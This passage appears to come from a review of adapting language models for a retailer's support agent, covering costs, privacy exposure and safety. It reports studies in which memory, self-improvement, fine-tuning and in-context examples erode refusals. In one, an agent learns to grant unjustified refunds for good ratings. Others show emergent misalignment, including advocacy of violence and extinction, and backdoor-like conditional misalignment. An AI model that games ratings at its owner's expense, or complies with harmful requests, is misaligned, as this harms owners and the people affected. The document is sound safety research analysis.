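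The estimates for open models also include only the computing time the company uses. At $0.69 an hour, the tuned Llama's $0.78 covers a little over an hour. If the retailer kept that processor running all month to answer customers at any time, it would pay about $497 even if few customers wrote. The same amount would buy about 36,000 queries with DP-ICL on GPT-4 Turbo, or about 930,000 with PromptPATE on Claude. A small retailer might find the hosted model cheaper, especially since these figures leave out the staff needed to run its own model.

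### What the provider sees

Cheaper tokens do nothing about exposure to the provider. Hanke and colleagues identify three points at which private data can leak from an adapted model:

- While preparing the prompt, the company may send its private examples to the model's provider.
- When someone uses the system, the provider receives that person's query.
- The answers may reveal the company's examples to the people who ask.

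The private prompting methods limit the third kind of leak, but DP-ICL and PromptPATE still send the private examples to the provider. DP-OPT prepares the prompt on a local model and sends only the finished prompt, which has a privacy guarantee. This requires a capable open model on the company's own computers, and Hanke and colleagues found that tuning the local model worked better than using it to write prompts.

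Every method that uses a hosted model exposes queries to the provider, which has to read a customer's new complaint to answer it. Differential privacy protects only the adaptation data. Computing on encrypted queries could in principle prevent this exposure, but in 2024 it was not practical for models of that size.

Hanke and colleagues conclude that companies should adapt open models locally. But their main comparison changes two things at once: the open models were tuned and run locally, while the closed ones were prompted and hosted. Exposure to a provider depends on where the model runs, so a frozen open model on the retailer's own computers would keep tickets and queries from a provider as well as a tuned one would.

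The choice also depends on whether an open model is good enough. Memory can sometimes make up for a weaker model. In the *ReasoningBank* tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash with memory beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro without memory on WebArena, 48.8% to 46.7%. On software tasks it remained far behind, at 38.8% against 54.0%. A company whose agent does complex work may still have to choose between using a better agent and keeping its data from a provider.

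### Ordinary experience weakens refusals

A memory that makes an agent more capable can also make it more likely to carry out harmful requests. In a study of agents that learn from their own experience, Zhao and colleagues kept the weights of seven models frozen and filled the agents' memories with records of harmless tasks. They then gave the agents harmful requests and measured how many the agents carried out.

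The table gives results on BrowserART, a set of harmful tasks for web-browsing agents. The online memory was ReasoningBank. For the last column, the researchers removed the records and lengthened the agent's instructions by the same amount.

| Model | No memory | Offline memory | Online memory | Longer instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 50% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 23% | 22% | 17% |
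| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 61% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 53% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 77% | 79% | 68% |

Longer prompts had little effect, so the content of the records must have caused most of the change. With the offline memory, all seven models also got worse on a second set of web tasks and on household robot tasks. Retrieving more records at each step made GPT-4o less safe, and safety had not recovered after 800 steps of online learning.

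Zhao and colleagues explain that an agent learns from the records how to act and finish tasks, but not when to refuse. They examined cases in which adding a record made a safe response unsafe. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, half of these cases came from general routines for completing tasks. Another 45% came from actions that were harmless in the original task but dangerous in the new one, such as lighting something in a household.

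Some of the apparent loss of safety was a gain in ability. In the household tests, 18% to 39% of the changes, depending on the model, happened because a record helped the agent format its output correctly. The agent had avoided harm before only because its attempt failed. This is no better for someone worried about harm, but it means the earlier scores overstated how often the agent refused.

One remedy is to store examples of refusal. The researchers mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agent's experience and controlled whether it remembered carrying them out or refusing them. Records of carrying them out made the agent even less safe. Records of refusing them largely stopped the decline in safety, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks because it had started refusing those too. A support agent that remembers turning away fraudsters might also refuse an honest customer's refund request.

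### An agent that learns to give refunds

An agent can also learn from its memory to seek good ratings at its owner's expense. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. In one experiment, a customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of simulated conversations and stored the outcomes. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, so it learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

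The retailer's agent could therefore become too generous even if no fraudster plants a ticket. One satisfied customer with a weak claim might be enough, particularly if the retailer uses customer ratings to decide which cases count as successes.

Shao and colleagues tested this more systematically with 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They wrote the agents' memories so that an action that had worked before would be wrong in the new situation. In one case, a medical agent whose memories showed reassurance working well told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Across seven leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agents took the harmful action 71.8% of the time on average, but never did so without the memories. Because the researchers designed the cases to mislead, this figure measures how strongly agents follow precedent, not how often they would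 take harmful actions in ordinary use.

Another test used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. Before it stored any experience, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code. After three rounds of ordinary software tasks, it refused 54.4% of such requests and successfully produced harmful code for 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9% and lowered the rate at which it successfully produced harmful code to 13.1%. The same instruction reduced the rate of harmful actions in the 40 misleading cases to 51.4%.

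Even without a memory, an agent with frozen weights can start refusing fewer harmful requests when a program optimises its workflow. Shao and colleagues had a program search for a better sequence of steps for writing code. The best design made three attempts and chose among them. It cut refusals of harmful coding requests from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, including malicious ones.

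### Fine-tuning weakens refusals too

Tuning a model on even a small amount of harmless data can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, even with LoRA, according to earlier work cited in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

Hanke and colleagues tuned Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct to summarise chats, some of which contained swearing or harassment, and the model became much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Without safety instructions, the original model complied with 36% of these requests, the tuned model with 64%, and a model tuned with differential privacy with 48%. A short safety instruction in the prompt lowered the figures to 1%, 38% and 9%, so tuning had also made the model much less responsive to that instruction.

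Differential privacy helped, probably because it limits how far any single chat can move the weights. It may also have helped by making the model learn less from the chats overall. Neither version refused more than 3% of harmless requests.

Models also became less safe when they trained on tasks they had made up. Shao and colleagues tracked two such models and found that safety fell gradually over 200 training steps, unlike the sudden change in the customer-service agent's memory. Later safety training raised one model's safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

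### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Domingues and colleagues describe how Betley and colleagues discovered this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. The tuned model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated human extinction.

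Using LoRA does not prevent emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites experiments that produced it with everything from full fine-tuning to LoRA at rank 1, the smallest possible. The content of the training data matters more than the tuning method. Domingues and colleagues tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models showed almost none. A retailer that tunes on honest, sensible replies therefore has more reason to worry about weaker refusals than about emergent misalignment. This would not apply if it tuned on tickets in which staff had misled customers.

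The effect is also more predictable than the early examples suggest. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared how the original model represents a test prompt x with how it represents the training prompts:

distance = 1 − cos(h(x), h̄)

Here h(x) is the list of numbers that one of the model's middle layers calculates for the prompt, and h̄ is the average for the training prompts. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data produced more harmful answers after tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content also reduced the misbehaviour by an average of 52.5%.

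These results suggest that a support agent tuned on bad replies would probably misbehave most on questions that resemble customer complaints, so a company should look for problems there. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) adds that mixing other data into the training can hide the problem instead of removing it. The model then behaves well on ordinary tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles the bad training data, much like a model with a backdoor, and this can happen without an attacker.

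### The same effect from examples in a prompt

Bad examples can cause broad misbehaviour without any training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave models eight examples of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked 64 wide-ranging questions. They presented the advice either as demonstrations of an assistant's answers or as documents to consult.

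Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved less than 1% of the time when given advice in documents, and about 30 percentage points more often when given the same advice through demonstrations. To check that it wasn't just repeating reckless advice, the researchers removed every question related to money, physical risk, medicine or crime. The model still gave misaligned answers to 28.6% of the remaining questions after the financial demonstrations, compared with 1.1% after the documents.

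Other models were less susceptible. With the financial advice, Grok 4.1 had a gap of 10.9 points, and several other commercial and open models had none. We can't tell from the experiments whether fine-tuning the same models on the same eight examples would have done more damage.

The most important factor for Gemini was whether the prompt presented the advice as behaviour to continue. Given a log of earlier replies, the model misbehaved 3.9% of the time, but this rose to 52.3% when the prompt also asked it to continue in the same style. With documents, the same request raised the rate from 0% to 68.0%. Harmless texts of the same length did not have this effect, so the harmful content was also necessary.

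An agent's memory often presents its records this way, as examples of what to do next. The retailer could instead label old tickets as evidence about past cases, as Shao and colleagues did when they told their agents to treat memories as references. When Liu and colleagues used a system message to mark the bad examples as untrusted evidence, a human reviewer found no misaligned answers in the sample checked. They did not test attackers who adapt to such a label. The label might also make the memory less useful, since ReasoningBank improves an agent's work by having it follow the recommendations in its records.
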